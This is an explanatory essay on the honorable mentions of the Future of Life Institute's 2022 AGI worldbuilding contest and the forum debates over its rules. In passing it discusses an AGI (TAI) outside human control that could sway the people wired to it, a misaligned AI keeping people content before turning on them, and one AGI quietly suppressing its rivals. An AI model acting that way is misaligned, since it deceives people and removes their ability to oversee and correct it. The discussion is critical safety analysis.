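# The honorable mentions of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 Worldbuilding Contest and their hopeful AI futures

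## What was the 2022 contest, and which entries count as honorable mentions?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, including AI, ran the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. FLI asked teams to describe a plausible and desirable world in 2045 that has artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Of 144 entries, 20 became finalists. Eight finalists won the first, second and third prizes and later featured in an FLI podcast series. The other twelve are the honorable mentions, although that label needs some justification because FLI announced its results by numbered place.

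Worldbuilding comes from fiction. Writers and film studios work out the history, politics and technology of an invented world so that its stories are consistent. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, FLI's executive vice-president, gave Star Wars as an example: faster-than-light travel is easy there, AI has got no further than human-level robots, and anything out of Star Trek would look wrong. The contest applied this method to the real world in 2045. Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said that year was near enough that most people could picture themselves still alive in it.

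### Why FLI wanted good futures

In the launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, FLI's staff wrote that half of its mission is to promote uses of technology that benefit life on Earth, although people tend to associate it with the other half, which concerns catastrophe and extinction. They gave four goals for the contest: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for FLI's policy work and projects, to meet possible collaborators outside its usual network, and to improve its messaging.

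The hope of finding policy ideas had a precedent in FLI's 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit, where 40 or 50 people did a similar exercise with similar rules. Aguirre said the meeting produced the idea of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, which would have to act in their user's interest as a doctor or lawyer must act in a client's. That idea led to two published papers. Aguirre doubted that FLI would have thought along those lines otherwise, because people who start from the present tend to imagine small adjustments to it. Having to describe somebody's ordinary day in 2045 raises questions they had not considered, such as who owns the self-driving car and whether it spies on its passenger.

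The messaging goal came from a worry about FLI's own warnings. Its staff feared that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome, regardless of its probability, and turn against a technology altogether. The usual remedy is to pair the warning with something positive, but FLI had little to offer because few people had worked out what a good future with AGI might contain.

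Because the contest was partly a search for policy ideas, a finalist's rank may matter less to a reader. An entry could contribute a policy idea through a single good institution, whatever the judges thought of its stories or artwork. Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum, in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), that new institutions in the entries "can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world."

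### What an entry had to contain

Every world had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with a set of ground rules. FLI's formal definitions of the first two terms were on the contest's own site, but Aguirre also explained them in the podcast. A plausible world makes sense, does not contradict itself, obeys the laws of physics and has technology that could exist by 2045. An aspirational world is one that "we would like to inhabit." FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page told contestants that worldbuilding is not prediction and that they need not keep to the most probable scenarios. The plausibility requirement was therefore fairly loose, since contestants could meet it with a world they thought improbable, as long as it was coherent and possible.

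The ground rules fixed seven facts about the world of 2045:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world one sector at a time.
- The US, the EU and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
- The world still has its difficulties, but it has avoided major wars and other catastrophes on a global scale.
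- Life in 2045 is not dystopian, and the outlook is good.

Aguirre described this as changing one large thing, AI, while keeping much of the rest close to its present state. The rules excluded both a single world government and a planet of countless small powers. Aguirre admitted a tension between AGI letting machines do most intellectual work and the world remaining recognisable. Entrants had to resolve it by explaining which events and institutions had kept AGI under control. In January, FLI added a note to the launch post explaining that it had assumed peace and stability so that entrants would concentrate on how the world kept them. Several readers of the post objected that no plausible story could satisfy all seven rules.

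An entry had four parts. The longest was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events (such as a new treaty or invention) and one data point (such as a rise in GDP or a change in life expectancy) for each year. FLI accepted timelines with gaps, though the gaps put them at a disadvantage in judging, and disqualified any that covered fewer than ten years. Entries also included two "day in the life" stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045.

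For the third part, entrants answered fourteen set questions, mostly in under 250 words each. Three were directly about AI: how the world had kept AGI safe and controlled, whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, and how countries had avoided an arms race. Entrants had up to 500 words to explain who held national decision-making power in the US, the EU and China. The remaining questions were about the distribution of wealth, a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, an important non-AI technology, the regulation of new technologies, and the transformation of one economic sector. They also covered the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, human rights in the US and a second country, and how people found fulfilment.

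The last part was an original non-text piece, such as a picture, a video or music, no more than five minutes long. This requirement put off some readers of the launch post who were confident only in their writing. But FLI wanted teams with mixed skills. It also asked that the four parts refer to one another, so an institution from the answers might appear in a story, for example.

The format makes the entries easier to compare because every finalist had to address AI control, arms races and inequality, even if the team was more interested in other subjects.

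### Entries, prizes and judging

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. By FLI's count, 144 teams took part, with 352 people from 44 countries. Roughly 500 teams had registered, according to The Millennium Project (2022), a futures-research organisation that entered a team, so most never finished. FLI named the 20 finalists in May and announced the winners on 30 June, instead of 15 June as planned.

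| Prize | Number | Amount each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 |
| Judges' discretionary | up to 5 | up to $2,000 |

Sources differ on the total prize money, which is "$100,000+" in FLI's launch post, "up to $100,000" on its contest page, and up to $140,000 in the IEEE Spectrum article. The amounts in the table add up to only $60,000, or $70,000 with every discretionary prize. The gap probably comes from a bonus for teams. FLI enlarged the prizes for larger teams so that people would not enter alone to avoid splitting the money, and Aguirre said that a team of five would receive double. Doubling $70,000 gives $140,000, which may be the source of the magazine's figure.

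FLI first reviewed all the applications and passed the best to a panel of judges, as Jones reported in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Under the plan Yelizarova had described in February, the judges would choose 20 finalists, FLI would publish those entries online, and the public would have a month to comment and vote. The judges would then use that feedback in ranking the finalists, though she did not say how much it would count. Some of the feedback may have been partisan. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, a guide to the entries, finalist Jackson Wagner urged readers to send in their views and cheerfully called his own entry the best.

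It is unclear who sat on the panel, since FLI's newsletters refer only to "our panel of judges." The June newsletter that announced the winners also contains no judge's comments on particular entries. Readers can therefore only guess why one finalist placed third and another fourth. A low rank is weak evidence that the judges found a world implausible, since they may have disliked its video instead.

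FLI's public remarks about the finalists were warm but noncommittal. "We're not trying to push utopia," Yelizarova told IEEE Spectrum, adding that the finalists' worlds still had conflicts and struggles. The aim was to give people non-dystopian futures to work toward. When the results came out, Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, found "an abundance of good ideas in all of the shortlisted entries" and invited readers to keep sending feedback on all twenty.

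In 2023 FLI released a podcast series, *Imagine A World*, in which the host Guillaume Riesen interviewed the makers of "the eight winning entries", one world to an episode. This let them explain and defend their choices at length, a chance the series didn't give the makers of the other twelve. FLI said in the series that it was "not endorsing any one idea" and hoped to widen the conversation about which futures excite people, so a world's rank doesn't show whether FLI agreed with it.

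### Which finalists are the honorable mentions

The podcast features eight worlds, the same as the total number of first, second and third prizes (one, two and five respectively). Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" in Auckland, won first place with *To Light*. Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres came joint second with *Core Central*, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) calls *Meraki* in its announcement, *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Third prizes went to *Hall of Mirrors*, from Michael Vassar, and to *AI for the People*, by Chi Rainer Bornfree, Micah White and J.R. Harris.

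FLI's record is inconsistent about the rank of *Crossing Points*, by a five-person team in the UK. The written notes to its episode give it second place, but Riesen introduces it as a third-place winner. The remaining three are *Computing Counsel*; a scenario about better government from Wagner's team; and a world of "digital nations" by Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande of Nairobi. Yass won the only first prize, so each of these three must have won a second or third prize. The uncertainty over ranks does not affect which entries are among the eight.

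That leaves twelve finalists. The phrase "honorable mention" does not appear in the launch post's list of prizes or in the June newsletter, which has a heading for fourth place instead. The Millennium Project reported that its entry was "included in the group of fourth place", which suggests that several entries shared that place. FLI had promised ten fourth prizes, so either it awarded more than that or two of the twelve finished without a ranked prize. In the second case, a stricter use of "honorable mention" might cover only those two. It is more useful to count all twelve finalists below the top eight, whether or not they received $1,000. This is an inference from the prize structure and the podcast, since FLI did not define such a category in its announcements.

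Two of the twelve are easy to identify. One is the Millennium Project's entry, number 468, which is the best supported because its team reported their place on the day of the results. The Millennium Project chose five of its experts for the team: co-founders Jerome Glenn and Ted Gordon, with Elizabeth Florescu, Veronica Agreda and José Cordeiro.

The other is the solo entry of Rebecca Rapple, of Portland, Oregon, who imagined an AGI called TAI with a direct link to nearly every human brain. IEEE Spectrum profiled Rapple as a finalist in May 2022, and her world is not among the eight in the podcast, so by elimination it is an honorable mention. The same article profiled the Nairobi team, which finished in the top eight, so press coverage from before the ranking doesn't show which finalists became honorable mentions.

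## What futures do these entries describe?

Of the twelve honorable mentions, Rebecca Rapple's world has the fullest public description, because IEEE Spectrum corresponded with her and quoted from her entry. The team and rank of the Millennium Project's entry are clear, but descriptions of its AGI are scarce, and the best guide to the group's ideas is a report it published two years later. The other honorable mentions seem to have attracted little attention outside the contest's website.

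### Rebecca Rapple's TAI

TAI, the AGI in Rapple's world, connects to nearly everyone through brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine. Under FLI's ground rules, AGI has existed for at least five years by 2045.

Humans do not directly control TAI. According to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, TAI has declared that "she loves every soul," and people trust her and think she is helping them live better lives. FLI had asked every team how its world kept AGI both safe and controlled, and Rapple's answer seems to be that an AGI can be safe without being controlled. AI safety researchers often distinguish control, which means that people can stop or correct an AI system whatever its aims are, from alignment, which means that its aims are good to begin with. Rapple's world depends on alignment, but the public's trust is weak evidence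 that TAI is aligned, because she has a direct connection to the brains of the people who trust her.

TAI also devised the world's main currency, Contribucks. People earn Contribucks through positive social contributions, and the money loses value the longer they store it, which economists call demurrage. At an illustrative rate of 2% a month, 100 Contribucks would shrink to about 78 after a year and about 30 after five years. People can avoid the loss by spending the money quickly, which keeps it circulating. Anyone who wants to stay rich in Contribucks has to keep contributing, although a rich person could presumably still buy land or another asset that holds its value.

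The merchant and economist Silvio Gesell championed demurrage in the early twentieth century, and the Austrian town of Wörgl tried it in 1932 to get money moving during the Depression. To keep a note valid, its holder had to buy a stamp each month worth 1% of the note's value. In Rapple's version, people must earn the currency by doing good for others, so somebody has to decide what counts as a positive contribution and how much it is worth. It is unclear who does this, but TAI is the obvious candidate because she designed the system and is linked to almost everyone. If she does decide, she would have a great deal of influence over how people behave without giving orders.

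The entry shows daily life in this world most clearly through COMMUNITAS, a virtual experience that people routinely plug into. Rapple's entry describes it as an "ecstatic group experience where sentience communes," in which people share one another's experiences directly through TAI. The anthropologist Victor Turner used the word *communitas* for the sense of equality and fellowship that people can feel when a ritual suspends their ordinary ranks. Those ranks return when Turner's rituals end, but in Rapple's 2045 an AGI runs the experience and keeps it always available.

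Rapple, who calls herself a pragmatic optimist, told IEEE Spectrum that for a relationship with AI to be truly positive and transformative, AI has to help humanity become better: "Better to ourselves, our neighbors, our planet." Contribucks and COMMUNITAS both fit that purpose, since the currency rewards people for helping others and the shared experience lets them feel what others feel. Rapple was at least as interested in how an AI system could get people to behave well as in how people can make an AI system behave well, which is the subject of most writing on AI safety.

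### The Millennium Project's 2045

Rapple worked alone, while entry 468 came from five professional futurists, including Jerome Glenn, chief executive of the Millennium Project, and the chairs of its branches in Bolivia and Venezuela.

The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) invited the public to comment on the group's timeline, stories, answers and five-minute video, but did not describe the world they depict. The Millennium Project reported that the video, released in English and Spanish, had over 1,000 visits and 100 likes by the day of the results.

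The entry seems to have been reused in *State of the Future 20.0*, a 500-page report that the group released in 2024. Mindplex's article on the report, *State of the Future 20.0* (2024), lists a part called "Beneficial AGI Competition," which discusses the issues and opportunities of 2045 and follows a single day in that year to illustrate how AGI could greatly improve life. The year, subject and format match FLI's contest, so this part is probably the entry itself or a reworking of it. According to the executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future*, the fourth chapter includes "potential beautiful futures for 2045." Neither summary gives a date for AGI's arrival, an event from the timeline or a detail of the day.

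The executive summary is more specific about how the group thought AGI should be governed. It divides AI into three kinds:

- **Narrow AI** covers everything from tools with one purpose, such as diagnosing cancer, to the generative AI of 2024.
- **General AI** can learn, edit its own code and find new solutions to new problems, as well as a person could or better. Given an objective, it might search databases, telephone people and rewrite its code to gain an ability it lacked.
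- **Superintelligence** sets its own goals and acts independently of human control, in ways that people cannot understand.

The group mainly feared an uncontrolled transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. The US, China, the EU, Japan, Russia and several corporations are racing to build AGI, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Thousands of unregulated AGIs could then communicate, compete and form alliances too sophisticated for people to follow. A superintelligence could emerge from their interactions, which the Millennium Project called an existential threat.

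Its remedy was to start building national and supranational systems of governance before AGI arrives. For the report, the group organised the views of 55 AGI experts on 22 questions about the transition. A separate panel of 299 futurists and other experts assessed 40 possible regulations and related issues, and five models of global governance. The group also thought cooperation between the US and China was essential. According to the executive summary, "it is difficult to be optimistic about the future" without it.

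By these definitions, TAI looks closer to a superintelligence than to an AGI, because she acts outside direct human control. Rapple therefore built a hopeful future around something the Millennium Project considered a grave danger. The two might still want the same outcome, since the group worried about a superintelligence that nobody had prepared for. But Rapple's world relies on TAI's character, whereas the Millennium Project in 2024 wanted to rely on laws and institutions.

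The group's optimism also has a different basis. Its State of the Future Index combines 29 variables and projects that the human condition will be better in 2035 than in 2024 if current trends continue. The executive summary cites a rise in life expectancy from a little over 60 years in 1980 to a little over 73, and a fall in extreme poverty from most of the world's people to under 10%. It lists the environment and the concentration of wealth among the failures. The group's hopeful future is partly an extension of past progress, provided that governments can manage the new dangers, while Rapple's depends much more on people changing.

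Glenn's essay about 2040, *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything*, published by Imagining the Digital Future, gives some idea of the ordinary life he had in mind. It describes the start of a "self-actualization economy," in which machines have taken over labour and knowledge work, and people no longer need a job to earn a living or to respect themselves. Films, worldwide online games, UN summits and virtual-reality news draw them into a conversation about what kind of civilisation they want. Glenn's economy would loosen the link between a person's income and what they do for others, which Rapple's currency still maintains.

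None of this shows what the 2022 entry described. The report came out two years later, after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. It suggests that AGI could arrive within the decade, but the contest allowed any date up to 2040, and the team may have chosen a later one for its entry.

### Entry 335 and other uncertain cases

The six worlds described in Wagner's guide to the finalists all seem to have finished in the top eight, so the guide probably doesn't cover any other honorable mentions. The six include Wagner's own world, the Nairobi team's and the one by the seven Cambridge researchers. After FLI announced the results, a reader congratulated Wagner on predicting them "impressively well."

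The comments under the guide also mention entry 335. Wagner had recommended world 281, in which a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside people's bodies and improves their health and intelligence. Another entrant then commented as "the symbiotic sentient lichen responsible" for entry 335 and offered to colonise readers' lungs. Wagner assumed that he had confused the two worlds and apologised, but the entrant replied that there was no connection and that they had only been riffing on the idea of symbiotic fungi. The joke is therefore poor evidence about the world of entry 335, which may not contain any lichen. The entry's rank is not established either, so it could be in the top eight.

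Some contestants published their work themselves. In *Harmonic AGI* (Earthstar One, Ricketts and colleagues, 2022), AGI emerges in 2039 after almost 15 years of scrutiny by councils and committees. It arises from "Unity Logic," an invented algorithm that grows as more people take part. The entry's rank is unknown. In *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* (Wood, 2022), an AGI gives 72 days of training a year to everyone aged ten or over, but nothing indicates that this entry was a finalist.

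### A contrast from the top eight

The Nairobi team's world, like Rapple's, depends on AGIs of good character, but the team explains how they got that way. In this world, AGI comes from a new kind of computer. Conventional computers follow the von Neumann design, in which memory and processor are separate and data has to travel between them. The new machines integrate memory fully into processing, and their makers use them to copy the structure of the human brain.

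Each AGI starts as a copied brain, which people then bring up much as they would a baby, in a natural setting and with constant, affectionate human company. By 2045 there are over 1,000 of these "digital humans." People still widely use 2022-style machine learning for optimisation problems, but nobody in this world considers it true general intelligence.

The team told IEEE Spectrum that it wanted a future "strong on freedoms and rights for both humans and AGIs." It thought that an artificial person could mature only in a caring, respectful environment that allowed free creativity and open argument, which it called "conjecture and criticism." AGIs raised this way would not see themselves as separate from humanity and would have a human-like capacity for moral knowledge. They would therefore understand why it is wrong to turn all the matter in the world into paperclips, as a factory AI whose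 objective is to make paperclips does in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment.

This gives the Nairobi world a more definite account of safety than Rapple's. TAI herself has declared her love for every soul, whereas the Nairobi team described a method for producing good AGIs, though the method might fail. The Nairobi world also has many AGIs, so if one turned out badly, the others might notice and resist it. A world dependent on TAI would lack that check. But a large population of AGIs that talk to each other is close to what the Millennium Project warned about. The Nairobi team would presumably reply that its AGIs are members of society with a human upbringing.

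The AGIs also organise "digital nations," which people can join wherever they live and which bring health and social benefits. The Future of Life Institute, in its podcast episode on this world, connected the idea to low-income countries affected by climate change and asked whether all nations would eventually choose or have to go digital. A nation that doesn't depend on territory would appeal to people whose homes are becoming hard to live in.

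| World | Control of AGI | Number of AGI systems | Main new institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapple's TAI (honorable mention) | No direct human control; people trust TAI | One described, linked to nearly everyone | Contribucks, with COMMUNITAS as a shared experience |
| The Millennium Project's entry 468 (honorable mention) | Undocumented for the entry; the 2024 report favours national and supranational governance | Undocumented for the entry; the 2024 report warns of thousands of unregulated AGIs | Undocumented for the entry; the 2024 report assesses five models of global AGI governance |
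| The Nairobi team's world (top eight) | Human-like upbringing and moral knowledge; AGIs have rights | Over 1,000 | Digital nations open to people anywhere |

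## Which assumptions do these worlds share, and do they hold up?

FLI required entrants to describe a world that AGI has not ruined, so the fact that every finalist did so is not evidence of what they believed. Their own assumptions appear in the parts FLI left open. There are fewer of these than there seem to be, because some of the fourteen questions FLI asked also contained assumptions.

### What FLI imposed and what entrants chose

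For the question about AI safety, entrants had to explain how the world had kept AGI "safe and controlled, at least so far," given that AGI had existed for years and humans were still alive. They therefore had to assume success. They could decide how difficult it had been, but they had fewer than 250 words to explain how their worlds had solved a problem that nobody had solved in reality.

| Subject | What FLI fixed | What entrants decided |
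|---|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | 2040 at the latest | The year |
| Safety of AGI | AGI has stayed safe and controlled so far | How, and with how much difficulty |
| Number of AGI systems | Nothing | One, a few or many |
| Great powers | A steady balance between the US, the EU and China, and no major war | How countries avoided an arms race, and who makes decisions in each bloc |
| Institutions | At least one new one matters | What it does |
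| Wealth | Nothing | Whether inequality has grown or shrunk |
| Economic change | Rapid, one sector at a time | Which sector to describe |

Few patterns remain among the entrants' own choices, and the one with the most evidence is new forms of government. In his guide to the finalists, Wagner described prediction markets (where the prices of bets serve as forecasts) and liquid democracy (where voters can lend their votes to people they trust) in his own world, digital nations in the Nairobi team's, and sortition, which fills public offices by lot, in world 262. But these worlds all seem to have finished in the top eight rather than among the honorable mentions, and FLI had asked every entrant for a new institution. Rapple, whose entry is an honorable mention, chose a currency as her institution.

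Rapple and the Nairobi team both imagine a benevolent AGI that people trust, though they explain it differently. Other finalists did without one. In Michael Vassar's world, AGI stays out of practical affairs while narrow AI remakes everything. In Wagner's, better-run governments recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan before anyone builds a superintelligence. Rapple's currency, Contribucks, discourages hoarding, but one example is too little evidence that the honorable mentions generally expected a more equal world.

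Wagner, by then a finalist, made the broadest observation about the entries in a follow-up comment under the Future of Life Institute's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was surprised by "how dystopian and pessimistic many of the stories are." They were pessimistic about megacorporations and the climate but mostly optimistic about alignment, and he thought many contestants had not realised that alignment was a difficult and frightening problem.

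Wagner was a competitor with firm views on alignment, and he did not say how many entries he meant. The format may also explain part of what he saw, because the rules required the world to have dealt with AGI before the story began, while an author could still put corporations and floods into a story set in 2045.

### Could the world stay familiar for five years after AGI?

The forum's readers had started arguing about the rules when FLI announced them. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity (change so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after). If that happened, no story that followed the rules could be plausible. Another found the rules "actively inconsistent" and feared that fiction based on them would teach readers the wrong things.

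In *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*, Aguirre accepted some responsibility for the combination. FLI had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting," and had changed one thing at a time without claiming that the result was the most likely future. He also thought fast takeoff was not guaranteed. At the time, Metaculus, a forecasting site he co-founded, gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months.

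Mako Yass, who later won the contest, distrusted that number. He argued that people who expect a singularity have little reason to compete for points on a website, since the singularity would make the points meaningless, so the forecasts might come mostly from people who do not expect one. Aguirre replied that most of the site's top forecasters knew the arguments well. Even if his figure was right, FLI had asked for a world that its own preferred source gave a one-in-five chance.

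Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in which the rules are consistent. Under an influential definition of slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles over two. Doubling in eight years takes average growth of about 9% a year. If the economy reaches that rate halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, then four years of the slower doubling remain, followed by two years of the faster one, and the singularity comes later still. AGI would then precede the singularity by more than six years, when FLI required only five.

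Shah's example gives less support to the rule that 2045 should have a recognisable balance of power. In the fifth year after AGI, the economy in the example would be in its two-year doubling, growing by about 41% a year. It would end that year twice as large as when AGI arrived. Shah called 9% growth roughly double the existing rate, but it is closer to triple, since the world economy usually grows by about 3% a year. China's growth of around 10% a year for three decades was enough to transform world politics.

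In *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Czynski objected that even an eight-year doubling would cause moderate to major geopolitical disruption. Czynski also thought that an AGI able to improve itself would transform every sector at once within months, and probably weeks, so the contest rules amounted to "no takeoff at all." Shah's arithmetic counters the claim that a slow takeoff could not last five years, but Czynski was right that a steady balance between the US, the EU and China would be hard to maintain during a slow takeoff.

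Some readers looked for a way to have both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, asked whether FLI would accept a world in which AGI already has mature technology but hands it out slowly because people asked it to. The US, the EU and China would have no real power, but the AGI would keep delegating decisions to them because people wanted those institutions to matter. Wagner thought this was exactly the sort of work FLI wanted. He imagined telling an aligned superintelligence to provide 15% growth a year for 30 years and quietly discourage wars. At that rate, an economy doubles about every five years, as it does over the first five years of Shah's example.

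Czynski answered that restraint by one AGI would not restrain the others, and that a second or third developer would soon build a system with different goals and "flip the table." Another commenter, Robert Kralisch, replied that a true AGI could suppress its rivals without causing much of a stir. If so, that AGI controls the world, and the three powers only appear to balance each other. The world would satisfy FLI's rule in name but lose the main benefit of a balance of power, which is that nobody can overrule everyone else.

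One commenter who planned to enter the contest found the five-year rule "kind of trivial" to satisfy, even though they intended to assume that AGI would emerge abruptly and be very hard to align or contain.

### Playing on "easy mode"

Kokotajlo objected to how authors were likely to reach a good future, not to FLI asking for one. Some factors that determine how AI turns out are beyond anyone's control, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and whether a small accident will warn people before a large one. An author who needs a happy ending will tend to assume whatever is most convenient about each, which Kokotajlo called playing on "easy mode."

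As an analogy, he imagined someone asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. Writers would have described a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, masks and vaccines that worked better, and a public that complied more readily. A government guided by those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to cause economic and psychological damage but too mild to control the virus, because nothing harsher was needed in the stories.

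Kokotajlo's test therefore lets authors be as ambitious as they like about what people do, as long as they are realistic about the conditions people do it in. Aguirre agreed that the interesting cases are those where things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck," and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. Kokotajlo suggested telling entrants that judges would mark down convenient background facts. He thought it even more important to warn anyone who planned to work towards one of these worlds. FLI did not mention takeoff speed or the difficulty of alignment in the note it added to the post in January.

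By this test, Rapple's world looks like easy mode. TAI loves every soul, but IEEE Spectrum's account of the entry includes nothing that people did to make her that way. Human agency matters in the Nairobi team's world, where AGIs turn out well because people raise them carefully, but the plan depends on the lucky fact that brain-like computers are the route to AGI. The Millennium Project's 2024 proposals do better because they would have governments do something very difficult before AGI arrives, and they don't rely on AGI being naturally kind.

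Wagner defended unlikely stories up to a point. If AGI has a 70% chance of ending in disaster, he argued, it is fair to write about the other 30%, but a story about a 0.001% chance could mislead people by making the outcome seem more likely than it is. He thought a detailed story can also set a goal, as the early plans of ambitious companies do. He gave the example of a rocket start-up that intends to pay for a Mars colony with cargo contracts and satellite internet. He conceded that the contest would encourage authors to say that alignment had turned out surprisingly easy. He also acknowledged that his own entry made the adoption of prediction markets sound effortless, though he considered it a long shot.

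Wagner also noticed that, because the timeline stops in 2045, the rules allow an entry to describe a world headed for catastrophe in 2050, with misaligned AI supplying better and better technology until it turns on people. He expected the judges to mark such an entry down for not being aspirational. But they would have to recognize the danger first, and a misaligned AI waiting to turn on people would try to keep them as contented in 2045 as they are with TAI.

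### Are reassuring futures dishonest?

Czynski had a more basic complaint, which would apply even to a carefully argued entry. FLI's rules required every entry to look normal, and Czynski considered a normal-looking future the least realistic kind, drawing on "Eutopia is Scary," an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is that Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century, but much of modern life would also amaze, disgust and frighten him, and a truly good future should affect people today in a similar way.

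Czynski therefore concluded that FLI's goals for the contest were harmful. FLI would be basing its choice of policies on fiction with false premises, and its search for collaborators would favour people who were good at imagining the wrong kind of future. Its public messages would mislead people, because "a positive vision which is false is a lie," and FLI might come to believe them itself.

Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that people with an aligned AGI would probably ask it to approach that state gradually so that they could adjust. He also argued that if a future is good, there must be an honest way to explain why. Otherwise its supporters could only keep quiet about where they were taking everyone, make up a pleasant substitute, or describe it so alarmingly that people refused to go. Someone explaining infinity does better to compare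 it to the stars than to apples in a bucket, although both comparisons fall short.

Czynski denied that such a description must exist, because it may be impossible to make what is good for a transformed humanity sound appealing in today's language. That may be true of the distant future, but it is a weak objection to a contest about life 23 years ahead. The charge of lying also goes too far, since FLI told entrants that worldbuilding was not prediction.

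But readers who came across the worlds elsewhere might have missed that warning. FLI was considering working with screenwriters and film-makers and publishing some of the short stories in major media outlets. Wagner worried that the most plausible path to a good 2045 might be one that FLI would be unwilling to publish, such as a small secret group controlling AGI, and that entrants might then write about something more respectable but less likely to work.

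### The assumptions in 2026

FLI's 2040 deadline for AGI falls between two very different forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had previously given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

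Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

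AI researchers gave a much later date in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If AGI took that long, FLI's deadline would be too early. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition, which includes physical work. The survey is also three years old, so the November forecast is based on much newer evidence.

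The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts often. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, and the large revision came in November. 2027 is therefore a serious possibility but not a settled date.

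An early arrival would not break FLI's rule that AGI had to exist for *at least* five years, but it would make the other rules much harder to satisfy. If AGI came in 2028, the world would have to stay familiar for 17 years, and Shah's example provides only a little over six. The acceleration is also an early form of the self-improvement that Czynski had in mind, since AI is helping to produce better AI. But it is evidence about research at one company, and does not show how fast the wider economy or the balance between countries would change.

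There is little new evidence for the assumption that current politics will survive AGI. *The future will be weirder than that*, a forum post from the same debate, responds to the claim that bans on cultivated meat would outlast AGI because farmers' lobbies support them. It argues that nothing obvious would preserve the political forces of 2026, and that even if alignment is solved, how present law could still apply is an open question.

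The assumption that alignment is easy has become harder to defend. Lifland and colleagues judged that companies were not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Short timelines also leave less time to establish the laws and institutions that the Millennium Project wanted in place before AGI. They count against the Nairobi team's expectation that AGI would need a new kind of computer, because the systems now accelerating research developed from the machine learning that the team's world treats only as a tool.

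The date of AGI's arrival has no bearing on the entrants' ideas about a good society, such as that money should lose value when people hoard it or that people should belong to nations without territory. Short timelines also do not show that an AI with good motives is impossible.

Kokotajlo has since helped to write a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They call it a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for," which is close to Wagner's defence of unlikely goals. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the world also makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and enters "mutually assured compute destruction," which resembles nuclear deterrence but targets AI computing facilities.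 A separate supplement covers the plan's assumptions.

Kokotajlo had asked FLI's entrants for roughly this kind of scenario, one that starts in danger and gets out through very difficult actions. But the scenario appeared in July 2026, and by November its authors thought AI might surpass top experts two years before the governments in it have to prevent superintelligence.

### FLI's later emphasis

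In 2022 Aguirre described the contest as the first step in a larger programme that would try other sets of assumptions, some more radical. FLI's public work then moved towards warnings. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training the largest AI systems. Aguirre later said the letter was a response to an out-of-control race without reasonable safety assurances, and that a pause should end only when developers had shown that the risk was gone.

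FLI's later creative contests had a different purpose. In 2022 FLI had worried that vivid pictures of danger could turn people against a whole technology. In 2024 its *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* invited work explaining what superintelligence is and the risks of developing it. Its 2025 *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for videos, stories and other digital media based on an essay in which Aguirre argued against building AGI and superintelligence for now.

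In October 2025 FLI also released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. An enforceable ban would be one answer to the first objection on the forum, because a world could then have AGI for five years without superintelligence following.
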